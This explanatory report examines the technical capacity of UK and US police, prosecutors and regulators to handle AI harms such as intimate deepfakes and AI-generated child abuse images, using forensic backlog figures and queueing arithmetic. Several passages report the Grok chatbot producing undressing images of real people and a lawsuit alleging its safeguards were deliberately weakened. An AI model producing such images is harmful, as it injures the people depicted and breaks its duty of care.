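# Technical capacity of police, prosecutors and regulators to deal with AI harms

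## How a report of AI abuse becomes a case, and where it can stall

Police, prosecutors and regulators enforce the laws against harm that people do with artificial intelligence (AI). To do this, they need to prove technical facts, such as who ran an account, whether software altered a photograph, or what a company's safeguards let through. An agency's technical capacity is the trained staff, tools and working time it has to find, examine and prove such facts.

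The harms covered here include AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is sexual images of children made or altered with AI, and intimate deepfakes, which are sexual images or videos of real people made with AI without their consent. Fraudsters clone the voice or face of a relative or company director to get money from a victim. The College of Policing, in *New training available on deepfake content*, tells officers that people often cannot tell a fake from the real thing, even when it imitates someone they know well. Hackers use AI models to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Some AI products cause harm in ordinary use because of how their makers built them, and regulators handle most of these cases.

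### A complaint to the police

Suppose a woman in England finds a sexual video online in which someone has used an AI tool to put her face on another person's body. Sharing the video without her consent is a crime, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create it, or ask someone else to create it, without her consent.

A case starts only if the victim reports the abuse. In *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, calls intimate image abuse "vastly under-reported". If she does go to the police, they triage the report, which means quickly checking how urgent it is and who should take it. This step can go wrong. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* (2026), by Fflur Jones, describes women who reported threats to share their images and were told by officers that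 nothing could be done until the images were shared, although the threat is itself an offence. Jones works for Refuge, a domestic abuse charity that campaigned to make such threats illegal.

Next the police have to identify the person behind the account. This may be quick if the person is a former partner. If it is a stranger, detectives ask the platform for its records or trace payments. Greater Manchester Police identified Hugh Nelson from his customers' payments (Rackham, 2025, *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*). He went to prison in October 2024 for making and selling abuse images built from ordinary photographs of children.

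Officers then decide which phones and computers to seize. Refuge's caseworkers report that police invited some suspects to a voluntary interview before seizing their devices, which gave them time to destroy evidence. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022) that there were too few digital media investigators, the officers who know how to find and secure digital evidence at a scene. Without their advice, other officers were more likely to seize too much.

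The devices now wait for digital forensics, the work of recovering and interpreting data in a way that a court will accept. A second triage sets their order. Every force that HMICFRS inspected graded submissions, typically as high, medium or low priority, and did so mainly on the facts of the case. Examination then has three levels:

- At the first, frontline officers use a kiosk, a terminal that previews a phone and copies data from it. It is quick and generally the least reliable.
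- The force's digital forensic unit does the second, with trained examiners and better equipment.
- Specialists do the third, on broken or encrypted devices and in the most serious cases.

Grading can go wrong because nobody knows what is on a device until someone has looked. HMICFRS cites a case in which a device had a low grade, so evidence of child abuse on it came to light months after it was submitted.

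In a deepfake case, the examiner looks for the original photograph, the AI tool, the finished file and any messages about it. Hash-matching software can find files that investigators already know about, but not a newly made image. Nobody on the Nelson case had hands-on experience of the 3D modelling program Nelson used. Its developers told the police what to look for in the code to establish whether he had used an AI face-transfer plugin. The chat logs were the most important evidence because they led police to the real children.

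After the examination, prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge. They may ask for more work first, and investigators complained to HMICFRS that prosecutors requested data on a "just-in-case basis". In the Nelson case, police and prosecutors agreed that a cartoon-like image would count as an indecent photograph if files or chats linked it to a real photograph. Another 1,391 images had no traceable source and stayed in the separate category of prohibited images.

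A charge leads to trial unless the defendant pleads guilty, as Nelson did. Kangs Solicitors explain that only a magistrates' court can hear the basic offence of sharing an intimate image, but that versions involving a threat or a further motive can go to the Crown Court. The maximum sentence there is two years in prison. After a conviction, the Crown Prosecution Service wants its prosecutors to ask the court to take away devices that hold the images.

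A long enough delay can end a case by itself, because some charges must be brought within a time limit. The ordinary limit is six months for offences that only magistrates can try. Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives prosecutors three years from the offence to bring a charge of creating or requesting a deepfake of an adult. Today's Family Lawyer reported a government amendment that also allows three years for taking or sharing an image, if the prosecution starts within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence.

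Jones collected figures on where cases drop out. The 25 police forces that gave usable answers recorded 21,905 intimate-image offences of all kinds, including deepfakes, between July 2021 and February 2026. Of these, 1,047 (4.8%) led to a charge or summons. In another 12,265 (56%), the police identified a suspect but charged nobody. The victim withdrew or could not go on supporting the investigation in 6,848 of those cases, and in the other 5,417 the victim was willing but the evidence was insufficient. Neither number is a clean measure of technical capacity, because victims withdraw out of fear as well as weariness, and evidence can be missing either because nobody examined the phone in time or because it never existed.

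American child abuse cases often begin with a report from a company rather than from a victim. Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. NCMEC forwards each tip to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, a network of state and local police units that handle such cases. The task force's lead agency then assigns the tip to a local affiliate, according to the California State Assembly's *National ICAC Program Background*.

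### A complaint to a regulator

The same woman could complain to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom describes its job as judging whether sites and apps have taken appropriate steps to protect people from illegal content, so it would treat her complaint as one piece of evidence about a company's systems and would not look for the man who made the video. Some cases begin this way. LexisNexis's *Ofcom launches investigation into online image boards over Online Safety Act 2023 duties* reports that an investigation into two image boards followed contact with victims and advocacy groups.

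The best-documented example involves Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. Around New Year 2026, users used it to undress real people in photographs. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. A week later it sent the first legally binding demands for information, according to an Ofcom update of February 2026. In February and March its researchers tested X, and Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). This testing is the step closest to a forensic examination, because staff have to work out what a product does without relying on the company's account of it.

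The remaining steps are mostly legal procedure. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think that X broke the rules, it issues a provisional notice with its evidence, X replies in full, and Ofcom then makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. The company can appeal. The case was still open after nine months and had not reached a provisional notice, according to the 14 October 2026 update in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

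The case still had an effect. Ofcom discovered that accounts without a verified age could, under certain conditions, reach pornography on X. X closed the gap, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding, so a count of final decisions would not include this change.

### Limits that more experts would not lift

Both routes can stall for reasons unrelated to technical capacity, such as a lack of legal authority. The Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but much of what a chatbot makes for a single user falls outside it. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

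Jurisdiction is a separate problem. Nelson's customers lived all over the world, and Manchester detectives cannot arrest a man abroad even when they can prove what he ordered. Companies also vary in how much they cooperate. The software's developers helped Nelson's investigators, whereas in September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a binding request for information.

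Political priority decides where money goes, and technical capacity takes trained staff as well as equipment. In 2021 a £5 million project, part of a Home Office package, offered forces new forensic equipment for rape and serious sexual offences. One force told HMICFRS that it had too few such cases to qualify, though it could have used the equipment for other victims. Other forces got equipment, including vans fitted out as mobile laboratories, but left some of it idle because they had no trained staff to run it.

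### Finding the bottleneck

An agency can be short of several things at once without each shortage reducing the number of cases it finishes. The bottleneck is the only step where adding capacity would let the agency finish more cases.

In a hypothetical example, a forensic unit receives 100 devices a month and examines 80. Each device is one case, and prosecutors can make 90 charging decisions a month. The backlog of devices waiting for examination to begin grows by 20 a month. After a year, 240 devices are waiting, which is three months' work. The table shows the monthly effect of hiring from that point on.

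| Invented example | Devices examined | Charging decisions possible | Cases finished | Unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80 | 90 | 80 | up 20 |
| More prosecutors | 80 | 120 | 80 | up 20 |
| More examiners | 110 | 90 | 90 | up 10 |
| More of both | 110 | 110 | 110 | down 10 |

Hiring prosecutors changes nothing, because they already have time to spare. Hiring examiners helps, but only up to 90 cases, where charging becomes the limit. The reform would then look like a success if judged by the laboratory's queue alone, because that backlog shrinks by 10 cases a month and is gone in two years. Over the same period, a new backlog of 480 cases builds up waiting for prosecutors.

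The Los Angeles ICAC task force received 36,575 tips in 2022 and 37,817 in 2024, according to the California State Assembly. Its investigations, including those it began on its own initiative, fell from 11,198 to 7,145. In San Jose, both tips and investigations rose by about a fifth over the same years. A shortage of tips clearly did not cause the drop in Los Angeles, but the totals don't show which later step did, or whether the task force had simply become more selective.

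### Waiting times and hidden demand

Little's law relates backlog to delay (Little and Graves, 2008, *Little's Law*). For a queue of devices, let L be the average number waiting, λ the average number that arrive each month, and W the average wait in months. Then L = λW. To see why, suppose N devices arrive over a long period of T months, and let A be the total device-months of waiting. The average backlog is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average wait is A/N, so the average backlog equals the arrival rate times the average wait.

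When devices leave a unit as fast as they arrive, the average wait is the backlog divided by the number processed each month, so a backlog of 240 devices at 80 a month means a three-month wait. In the invented unit, devices arrive faster than they leave, so the wait grows. If the unit takes devices in order, one that arrives at the end of the first year waits three months, and one that arrives a year later waits six.

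This difference determines what kind of help is worth buying. If a unit receives 80 devices a month and examines 80, but still has a backlog of 240 from an earlier bad year, every device will wait three months until the backlog is cleared. A one-off effort would fix that permanently. At £2,500 a phone, the top price that forces quoted to HMICFRS for private laboratories, it would cost £600,000. If the same money were spent on clearing the backlog of the unit that falls 20 devices behind every month, the backlog would return within a year. That unit needs enough permanent staff to examine at least 20 more devices a month, a quarter more than it can now. It should also have some spare capacity, because work arrives unevenly. Little and Graves make the same point about a maternity ward that holds 12.5 mothers on average, for which 13 beds would be too few.

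The formula holds whatever order the unit examines the devices in. If they need roughly equal work, triage that only reorders the queue shortens the wait for urgent cases, lengthens it for the rest and leaves the average unchanged. Triage can shorten the queue by keeping devices out of it. At Bedfordshire Police, digital media investigators advised at crime scenes and agreed with the laboratory what to submit and when. HMICFRS credited the force with lower demand, faster examinations and a smaller backlog.

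A queue also shrinks when people give up on it. If detectives in the invented example hear about the three-month wait and submit 20 fewer devices a month, the backlog levels off at 240 and the unit appears to have caught up, even though it examines no more devices than before. HMICFRS found that forces lacked detailed information on devices that officers had yet to submit, so its national count of about 25,000 waiting devices in 2022 was too low by an unknown amount. Many forces also could not say how many devices were waiting for a kiosk. Investigators told the inspectors that some victims had abandoned their cases because of the delays, which can also take devices out of the queue. Regulators' queues are even less visible, because a complaint that never becomes an investigation leaves no device for an inspector to count.

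## Four views of what holds enforcement back

Observers disagree about what governments should fix first. Many police forces cannot say how long their own queues are, so arguments about the bottleneck rest partly on what each observer sees. Police inspectors see devices waiting for examination, and victims of deepfakes see a platform leave a request for information unanswered. Analysts who find abuse images online see new ones arrive faster than anyone could investigate them, and some American senators see investigators leaving for other work.

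### Capacity comes first

The simplest explanation is that the laws exist but too few trained people are available to apply them. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, takes this view of online child sexual abuse cases in England and Wales. In the foreword to its report *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, published in April 2026, chief inspector Michelle Skeer wrote that demand "isn't only increasing but is exceeding resources". The findings come from two rounds of inspections covering all 43 forces, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse* (2026).

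The inspectors noted that prosecutors can already charge people who use AI to make indecent images of children, or to turn innocent photographs into indecent ones. They found the shortages inside the police. Many forces had too few investigators, even after inspectors had warned them, and there was no nationally accredited course in investigating online child sexual abuse. Some forces took up to two years to examine a device, which means they were short of people or equipment to do it.

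Differences between police forces strengthen the case. All 43 forces apply the same criminal law and deal with the same platforms, yet HMICFRS found that waits for an examination varied so much that it called them "a postcode lottery". It had already complained of "an enormous gulf in performance" in *Police forces overwhelmed and ineffective when it comes to digital forensics*, the press notice for its earlier forensics inspection. A gap in the law or an uncooperative company should hold back every force about equally, so the difference must come from the forces themselves.

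HMICFRS told forces to review their staffing by April 2027 and asked the College of Policing for a national course for investigators. It also wanted the Home Office and police chiefs to study whether all forces should buy triage equipment together.

Siegel Singh (2026) makes a similar argument about US state governments in *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. State legislatures pass AI laws that agency staff often lack the expertise, people or money to carry out. In 2023, for example, California ordered its technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used. The department polled agencies with two emails and reported that there were none. Siegel Singh lists seven publicly disclosed systems, including one that scores benefit applications for likely fraud.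 Some of the seven, such as a set of traffic pilots, may have fallen outside the legal definition, but it is hard to argue that the fraud scoring did. The department already had the legal duty to list such systems, and Siegel Singh proposes bringing technical experts into government through faster hiring and fellowships.

Staffing may also limit regulators of AI companies. The EU AI Act lets authorities demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without warning and, under some conditions, read source code. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that enforcement still depends on whether authorities have the people to use these powers. They think the AI Office, the EU body that supervises makers of general-purpose models, is probably understaffed and pays too little to attract specialists.

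In *Position*, a conference paper on technical talent in government, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) explain that regulators need expertise throughout their work and cannot just buy in advice at the end. Officials need it first to decide which risks matter, then to turn a broad aim into a requirement that someone can check, and finally to detect a breach. An early mistake can carry through to the later stages. After the Boeing 737 crashes, investigators found that engineers at the US aviation regulator had not fully understood the risks of the flight-control software involved. They had classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny.

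Reuel and colleagues add that skilled enforcers also prevent harm, because companies comply more readily when they expect a regulator to catch violations. They concede that little empirical evidence shows how prepared governments are. Hiring also cannot provide everything regulators lack. In 2024, for instance, nobody had a method for verifying whether a company was training a large model.

### Law and access to evidence come first

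Police cannot seize a device for a trained examiner to examine until they know whose it is. In September 2026, Thea Felicity reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* that police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases involving images made with Grok. According to the article, the users were anonymous or overseas, and victims said that X had not answered requests for information.

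A week later Alex Rivers, an outside contributor to the same site, argued that the UK's deepfake laws had "moved faster than the systems investigators need to enforce them". Rivers builds on Felicity's reporting in IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026), so the two articles count as one source.

If a company will not link an account to a person, or the suspect is abroad and out of reach, the laboratory has nothing to examine.

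Suppose police receive 100 reports of deepfakes and can identify a suspect in 10 of them, while their laboratory has time for 20 cases. The laboratory will finish 10, and would still finish 10 if its staff doubled. But if the platform answers police requests to identify suspects in 10 more cases, the laboratory can finish 20 without hiring anyone.

Regulators may also lack the law they need, which hiring more engineers cannot fix. When Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January 2026, the offence of creating an intimate deepfake was not yet in force. It was also not a "priority offence", the class of crime that the Online Safety Act requires companies to work hardest against. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, written for clients by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that the investigation would therefore not cover the use of Grok to create the images.

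European regulators face a longer wait because EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. Until then, even an authority with excellent staff will have no breach of those duties to prove. Once the duties apply, it may still be unclear who has broken them. In one expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% did not fit clearly into any of the Act's risk categories. The voluntary code for general-purpose models lets companies choose measures that they consider "appropriate", so an investigator may be unable to show that a company did too little, even after establishing exactly what it did.

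Gardhouse and colleagues also point to a problem of evidence that will grow with the use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent causes harm, the source may be the underlying model, a tool the agent used or the way a customer set the agent up, and different companies hold the records for each. Investigators need a right to see all of these records before any technical skill is useful.

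On this view, governments should first secure faster access to company records, reach agreements with other countries, and close the gaps in offences and regulators' remits. They should add examiners afterwards, when there is more for them to examine.

### Prevention at the source comes first

Helen Rance, who runs the work on child sexual abuse at the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), said that "policing cannot tackle AI CSAM [child sexual abuse material] alone", even though the NCA and police forces arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse. Rance called on industry to spend its money and expertise on "stopping this harm at source" (quoted in Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*).

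The argument begins with the difference between the time it takes to commit an offence and the time it takes to investigate one. With widely available add-ons, a user can adapt an image model to depict a particular child in as little as 15 minutes, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. HMICFRS found that an investigation by a specialist police team can take over 12 months. Offenders once needed several tools and some skill, but single applications now do the whole job, and the IWF fears "infinite violations".

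Police forces cannot easily hire fast enough to keep up with rapidly growing caseloads. The NCA's referrals of online child abuse cases to police forces, whether or not they involved AI, rose by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2024. A force that was just coping would have to finish two-thirds more cases to avoid falling behind. If referrals rose at the same rate for a second year, it would have to finish nearly three times as many cases as it did originally.

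Arrests also come too late for the victim. An image keeps circulating after its maker is in prison, and other people can use it to train a model that makes more. By contrast, a safeguard in a popular product applies to every user from the day it is installed, and a few companies are easier to reach than thousands of offenders.

Kerry Smith, who heads the IWF, wants the government to compel companies to build child protection into AI products, and the charity calls for mandatory testing before release. *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*, from the British security think tank RUSI, extends the point to adult victims, arguing that policing alone can never deal with a problem as systemic as the abuse of technology against women and girls.

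American attorneys general have taken a similar position in court. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer xAI, in November 2026. They allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. No court has yet ruled on that claim. Jess Davies, a campaigner whose own case Felicity covered, also blames the business model. In *Grok deepfakes*, Davies (2026) writes that women will continue to suffer the consequences while technology companies make money from online harm.

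Some people who put prevention first doubt that governments should do the checking themselves. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Private regulators can pay more than a ministry and may adapt faster.

Safeguards in a company's product don't stop offenders from misusing a model they have downloaded and altered. The IWF's analysts found one offender looking forward to using an "uncensored AI agent". Part of the answer is to intervene earlier by outlawing the altered tool itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, which HMICFRS expected Parliament to pass in 2026, makes it an offence to create, possess or supply an AI model built to generate child abuse images.

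### Direction and restraint come first

A government that pays for more investigators also decides what they investigate. In January 2026, Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Ruben Gallego, both Democrats, and 28 colleagues wrote to President Trump and two cabinet members about agents the administration had moved to immigration enforcement. "You have pulled agents away" from critical criminal investigations, they wrote, according to *Cortez Masto, Colleagues Demand Answers on Harms of Diverting Federal Agents* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2026). The *Letter from Senators about federal law enforcement* says the administration had moved nearly a quarter of FBI agents.

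Senator Ron Wyden had earlier asked an inspector general to look into reports about Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a federal agency that investigates crimes including online child abuse. Supervisors had reportedly told HSI agents not to take new cases so that they had more time for immigration arrests, according to his office's *Wyden Calls for Investigation Into Reported Diversion of Resources*.

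These agents kept their technical training when they changed jobs, but the government used it for other work. A larger budget does not necessarily help. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which includes HSI, more than doubled its number of officers while thousands of HSI staff were supporting deportation work, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Representative Seth Moulton. The senators are political opponents of the policy, and they did not know how many cases it had stopped. Their January letter asked for a list of paused investigations, including those into child exploitation and hacking (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026).

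British forces make similar choices less openly. HMICFRS found that some forces invest in teams whose arrests and solved crimes appear in the performance data senior leaders see. Teams that manage registered sex offenders lose out because the crimes they prevent are hard to count. After a critical inspection of Durham's force, Police Professional's *Online CSE* (2026) described a continuing risk that police treat online exploitation as a secondary harm. Chief constables who see it that way will probably spend an extra £1 million on other work.

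Civil-liberties groups agree with the senators that leaders decide where technical capacity is used. But the senators want more agents on these cases, whereas the groups want limits on what any agent can do with the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) warns of "mission creep", in which police promote surveillance systems to the public as a way to catch killers, then use them to enforce traffic laws and track protesters.

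Child protection has been a starting point for this kind of expansion. In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security reported that ICE used Clearview AI's face recognition only to investigate child sexual exploitation and abuse. Reader Supported News' *The Powerful Tools in ICE’s Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters* reports that by September a new contract also covered assaults on officers. A later lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago concerns Mobile Fortify, another face-recognition tool. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, the plaintiffs allege that ICE has used it in the field more than 100,000 times, although the agency had previously kept such technology for ports of entry and child exploitation cases.

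Phone forensics raises the same concern. The tools that recover a deepfake from a suspect's phone also recover a protester's messages, contacts and past locations. *ICE's Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026), by the campaign group No Tech for ICE, warns that agents could search, without a warrant, phones from raids or protests. In Axios' *ICE windfall from Trump megabill fuels surveillance juggernaut* (2025), Cooper Quintin of the EFF says ICE could also identify everyone whose phone had been outside one of its buildings three nights in a row, and pass the names to HSI.

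These groups want safeguards in place before a city buys a surveillance system, since a later government inherits any system that is already running. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, says that cities must first consider how surveillance data could be "weaponized, and against whom".

### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once the type of case is specified. The wait for a forensic examination may decide the outcome of a case against a former partner, while a case against a stranger abroad may never reach the laboratory. One police force can have both problems at the same time, so Skeer and Felicity could both be right about it.

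Skill can also make up for some missing access. The detectives who found Hugh Nelson through his customers' payments needed legal powers over financial records, but they also had to know to look there. With that skill, more investigators could solve some anonymous cases even if platforms remain slow. Skill also makes regulators' binding requests for information more useful, because staff can tell whether the answers are complete.

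Sometimes an agency needs both staff and powers. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines AI governance in North Carolina through interviews and state documents. An existing office can list the state's AI systems as part of its normal work, and the governor can order it to do so. A complaints process with real authority needs new staff to read the complaints and legal standing to issue orders, and public enforcement requires the legislature to act. One interviewee said that officials had paced some commitments to avoid demanding "too much effort and human capacity".

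Prevention also requires enforcers. If the government mandates safe design, as Smith wants, someone has to check that companies comply. Private assessors could do part of this, but Reuel and colleagues found them in short supply as well. Outlawing AI models built to generate abuse images gives police another offence to investigate, with devices to seize and examine. Rance wants industry to stop the harm at source and also wants governments to keep investing in police tools.

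The senators' complaint depends on capacity being valuable, because moving agents away from child abuse cases does harm only if those agents were finding offenders or protecting children. Civil-liberties groups can accept more forensic examiners if a court must authorise each search and the agency cannot reuse the data for other purposes. These rules take some working time, since an officer has to write the application and someone has to audit how the data is used.

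### Where they part

People disagree about whether enforcement can ever catch up. The IWF counts images and videos, whose number has no obvious limit, but police count suspects, and a man who makes 10,000 images can still be one case with one computer. A large enough police force could cope if AI mainly lets existing offenders make more material, but the case for prevention becomes much stronger if AI draws in many new offenders.

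Some police forces have longer waits than others, and HMICFRS treats the long waits as a sign that those forces need more trained staff and better equipment. The differences could equally arise because some chief officers give this work higher priority and organise it better, which would suggest that leadership matters more than money. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to compare forces that have similar staffing for their workload but different priorities.

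Victims' interests conflict most directly with those of civil-liberties groups over wider access to data. A power to make a platform name the person behind a deepfake account could also be used to identify a critic of the police. Limiting the power to serious offences helps only if the limit lasts, and the history of face recognition at ICE gives some reason to doubt that it would. Supporters of wider access can answer that a rule requiring a judge's approval is harder to weaken than an agency's own policy.

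People also disagree about new offences. A new offence helps a detective who has identified a suspect but has no suitable charge, while adding to the backlog of a force already two years behind on examining devices.

People on each side rarely make forecasts, so the predictions below are inferred from their premises. Two of the contrasts are especially useful tests. If an agency's budget grows while its child abuse investigations fall, and reports have not declined, staff numbers alone cannot explain the fall, and the agency's priorities become a likelier cause. If arrests and new abuse both rise year after year, that supports the case for prevention, though better detection could produce the same pattern.

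| What comes first | More staff | Better reports | Wider powers | Smaller budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Waits shorten and more cases finish | Triage is quicker, but devices still wait | Little gain; new offences lengthen queues | Waits grow and more victims withdraw |
| Law and access | Little gain where police have no suspect | Large gain if reports help identify the user | More suspects identified and charged | Little change in cases that were already stuck |
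| Prevention | More arrests, but new abuse continues | Faster arrests and removals, but new abuse continues | Large gain only if powers reach product design | Fewer arrests; the amount of abuse depends mostly on products |
| Direction and restraint | Gain only if leaders assign staff to these cases; more risk of misuse without limits | Little gain if leaders assign nobody to follow them up | More surveillance of other people unless limits hold | Cases fall most where leaders rank them low |

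## Do police delay or drop cases for want of staff and training?

The fullest evidence on police capacity comes from England and Wales, where HMICFRS inspects every force. Its April 2026 report on online child sexual abuse pools findings from two cycles of routine inspections, in 2021/22 and 2023–25, rather than from new visits to the 43 forces, so some of the findings are several years old. The inspectorate paused this part of the programme towards the end of the second cycle, after finding the same problems in both. Its inspectors tend to write of "some" or "many" forces without giving a number.

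Inspectors gave teams that investigate online child abuse 28 "areas for improvement" in the first cycle and 26 in the second. "Causes of concern", a more serious finding, rose from none to two. One went to a force that had got worse since inspectors told it to get more triage equipment. By the end of 2025 the inspectorate had closed both causes of concern and 11 of the 26 areas for improvement, so forces can fix some of these problems fairly quickly.

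Most reports from online companies reach British police through the NCA, which triages them and sends cases to local forces. The NCA received 25,645 reports in 2019 and 72,161 in 2023. It sent forces 12,469 referrals in 2023 and 20,704 in 2024, when the average force received about 480.

In one force, some officers had between 30 and 54 cases each, whereas managers at Cheshire step in if an investigator has more than ten. Another force had 81 referrals on which officers had not yet made an arrest or carried out a search. Some were more than a year old, and the force did not know the exact age of others.

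Little's law, which relates the length of a queue to the delay, also applies to an officer's caseload. An investigator with ten open cases, each lasting a year, can take on ten new ones a year. If all 20,704 referrals became year-long investigations, forces would need about 2,070 investigators to keep everyone at Cheshire's limit of ten cases, or half as many if the average case took six months.

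The real number is probably lower, because some referrals lead nowhere and HMICFRS says only that some investigations last over 12 months. But the calculation still shows how a slow laboratory can create a shortage of detectives. A case waiting for a phone to be examined takes less work than an active one, but the officer still has to reassess the suspect's risk and keep the victim informed. HMICFRS also describes investigators' workloads as unnecessarily high because of delays.

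Police are also short of training. There is no accredited national course, so most teams rely on general detective qualifications and experience. Officers often told inspectors that they did not feel well equipped because their training had not covered changes in offending and technology. The national guidance is 128 pages long, and HMICFRS considers it difficult to use.

Some forces have arranged their own training. Warwickshire commissioned a five-day course from an outside company. The Metropolitan Police wrote its own and requires people to take it before they join the team. In February 2026 the College of Policing was considering whether to adopt the Metropolitan course nationally, and HMICFRS gave it until 31 December to introduce a national one. Elsewhere, officers who supervise registered sex offenders were searching devices by hand with no digital training and asking each other what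 to do.

### How overload changes decisions

HMICFRS found that police forces often chose voluntary interviews over arrests to manage their workloads, and did not always consider the risk to victims. An arrest gives officers powers to search and seize, and lets them release the suspect on bail with conditions, such as limits on internet use, none of which is available with a voluntary interview.

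In one force, officers searched homes under warrant and took devices, but by default they did not arrest suspects who were not high risk and had no obvious access to children. They interviewed these suspects only after the phone examination, which could take up to 12 months, and the suspects were under no restrictions in the meantime.

Because the police already had the devices, this suspect had less chance to destroy evidence than the suspects in the cases Refuge's caseworkers described. But the suspect could still go on offending, and detectives put off questions that might have opened new lines of enquiry. The force changed its approach after the inspectors objected, which suggests that the delay was partly due to habit.

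Other forces arrested suspects but released them without bail unless they were high risk or had direct access to children. This saves officers from having to check bail conditions. But HMICFRS points out that offenders can also reach children online, including through live streams.

Teams also neglected cases that were waiting. Inspectors audited ten cases in one force and found that officers had not updated the intelligence on any of them while the devices awaited examination. If one of those suspects had moved in with a family with young children, the force might not have known to examine his phone sooner.

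One force let investigators send only one phone at a time to its forensic unit, and they might wait 12 months to send another. If a suspect had three phones, the third might not reach the unit for two years, and the unit's backlog would never include more than one of the three.

A shortage in one force can slow others. The national Child Abuse Image Database recognises images that police have seen before and sorts them by severity, which spares officers from viewing them again. It relies on several people grading the same image to check the grading. Some forces had backlogs of images they had not uploaded, which made the database less useful to everyone.

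The evidence that police delay cases is much stronger than the evidence that they drop them. In Computer Weekly's *The digital forensics crisis in policing*, a forensic investigator in northern England said that a few cases had collapsed because the digital evidence was not ready, in some because nobody had had time to do the work. The article also cites the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, which reported that over 30,000 prosecutions in England and Wales collapsed because of lost, damaged or missing evidence in the four years to September 2024. That total is not limited to digital evidence, and losing a phone is a different problem from not having time to examine it.

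### A backlog that stays at 20,000

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026) covers the whole forensic system in England and Wales. More than 20,000 digital devices were waiting for analysis, and the backlog "has not shrunk in years", according to a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*. ITV News' *'Reporting the case is my biggest regret'* (2026) reports that the number has barely changed since 2019.

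It is unclear whether the backlog has fallen since HMICFRS counted about 25,000 devices in 2022. Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, thought it was about the same. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Meir explained that forces start counting at different points. Officers may keep a phone for weeks or months before submitting it, and the forensics unit may triage it before adding it to the queue.

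Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that she did not know how much forces spent on forensics or how many delays there were. Her best estimate of spending was about £550 million for forensics of every kind, including about £90 million for private companies (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She also doubted that the backlog was a good measure, because if police take ten phones and laptops from a crime scene, the laboratory may process the crucial one within 24 hours and leave the other nine in the backlog without doing any harm.

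A constant backlog means that devices leave the queue as fast as they join it. Meir saw a constant backlog as some improvement, because police are seizing more devices and each holds more data. But a backlog can stay level for several reasons. For example, a force might once have seized 1,000 devices a year, examined them all and had 500 waiting, and now seize 1,500 a year and still have 500 waiting.

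| Invented example | Examined by the unit | Sent to private laboratories | Never submitted | Average wait in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 months |
| Now, if the unit has grown | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 4 months |
| Now, if private laboratories take the rest | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 6 months |
| Now, if officers hold devices back | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 6 months |

Both are probably happening to some extent. Meir said that about a third of forces use automated tools to search devices, which should raise output. Forces also send work to private laboratories when they can afford it and otherwise keep it in-house. The rule of one phone at a time deliberately holds devices back.

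If officers are holding devices back, extra capacity might not shrink the backlog, because detectives who heard that the unit was faster would send it phones they would previously have left in a store cupboard. The unit would finish more cases, but anyone who judged it by its backlog would conclude that the money had achieved nothing. The number of cases finished and the time from seizing a device to getting a result would be better measures.

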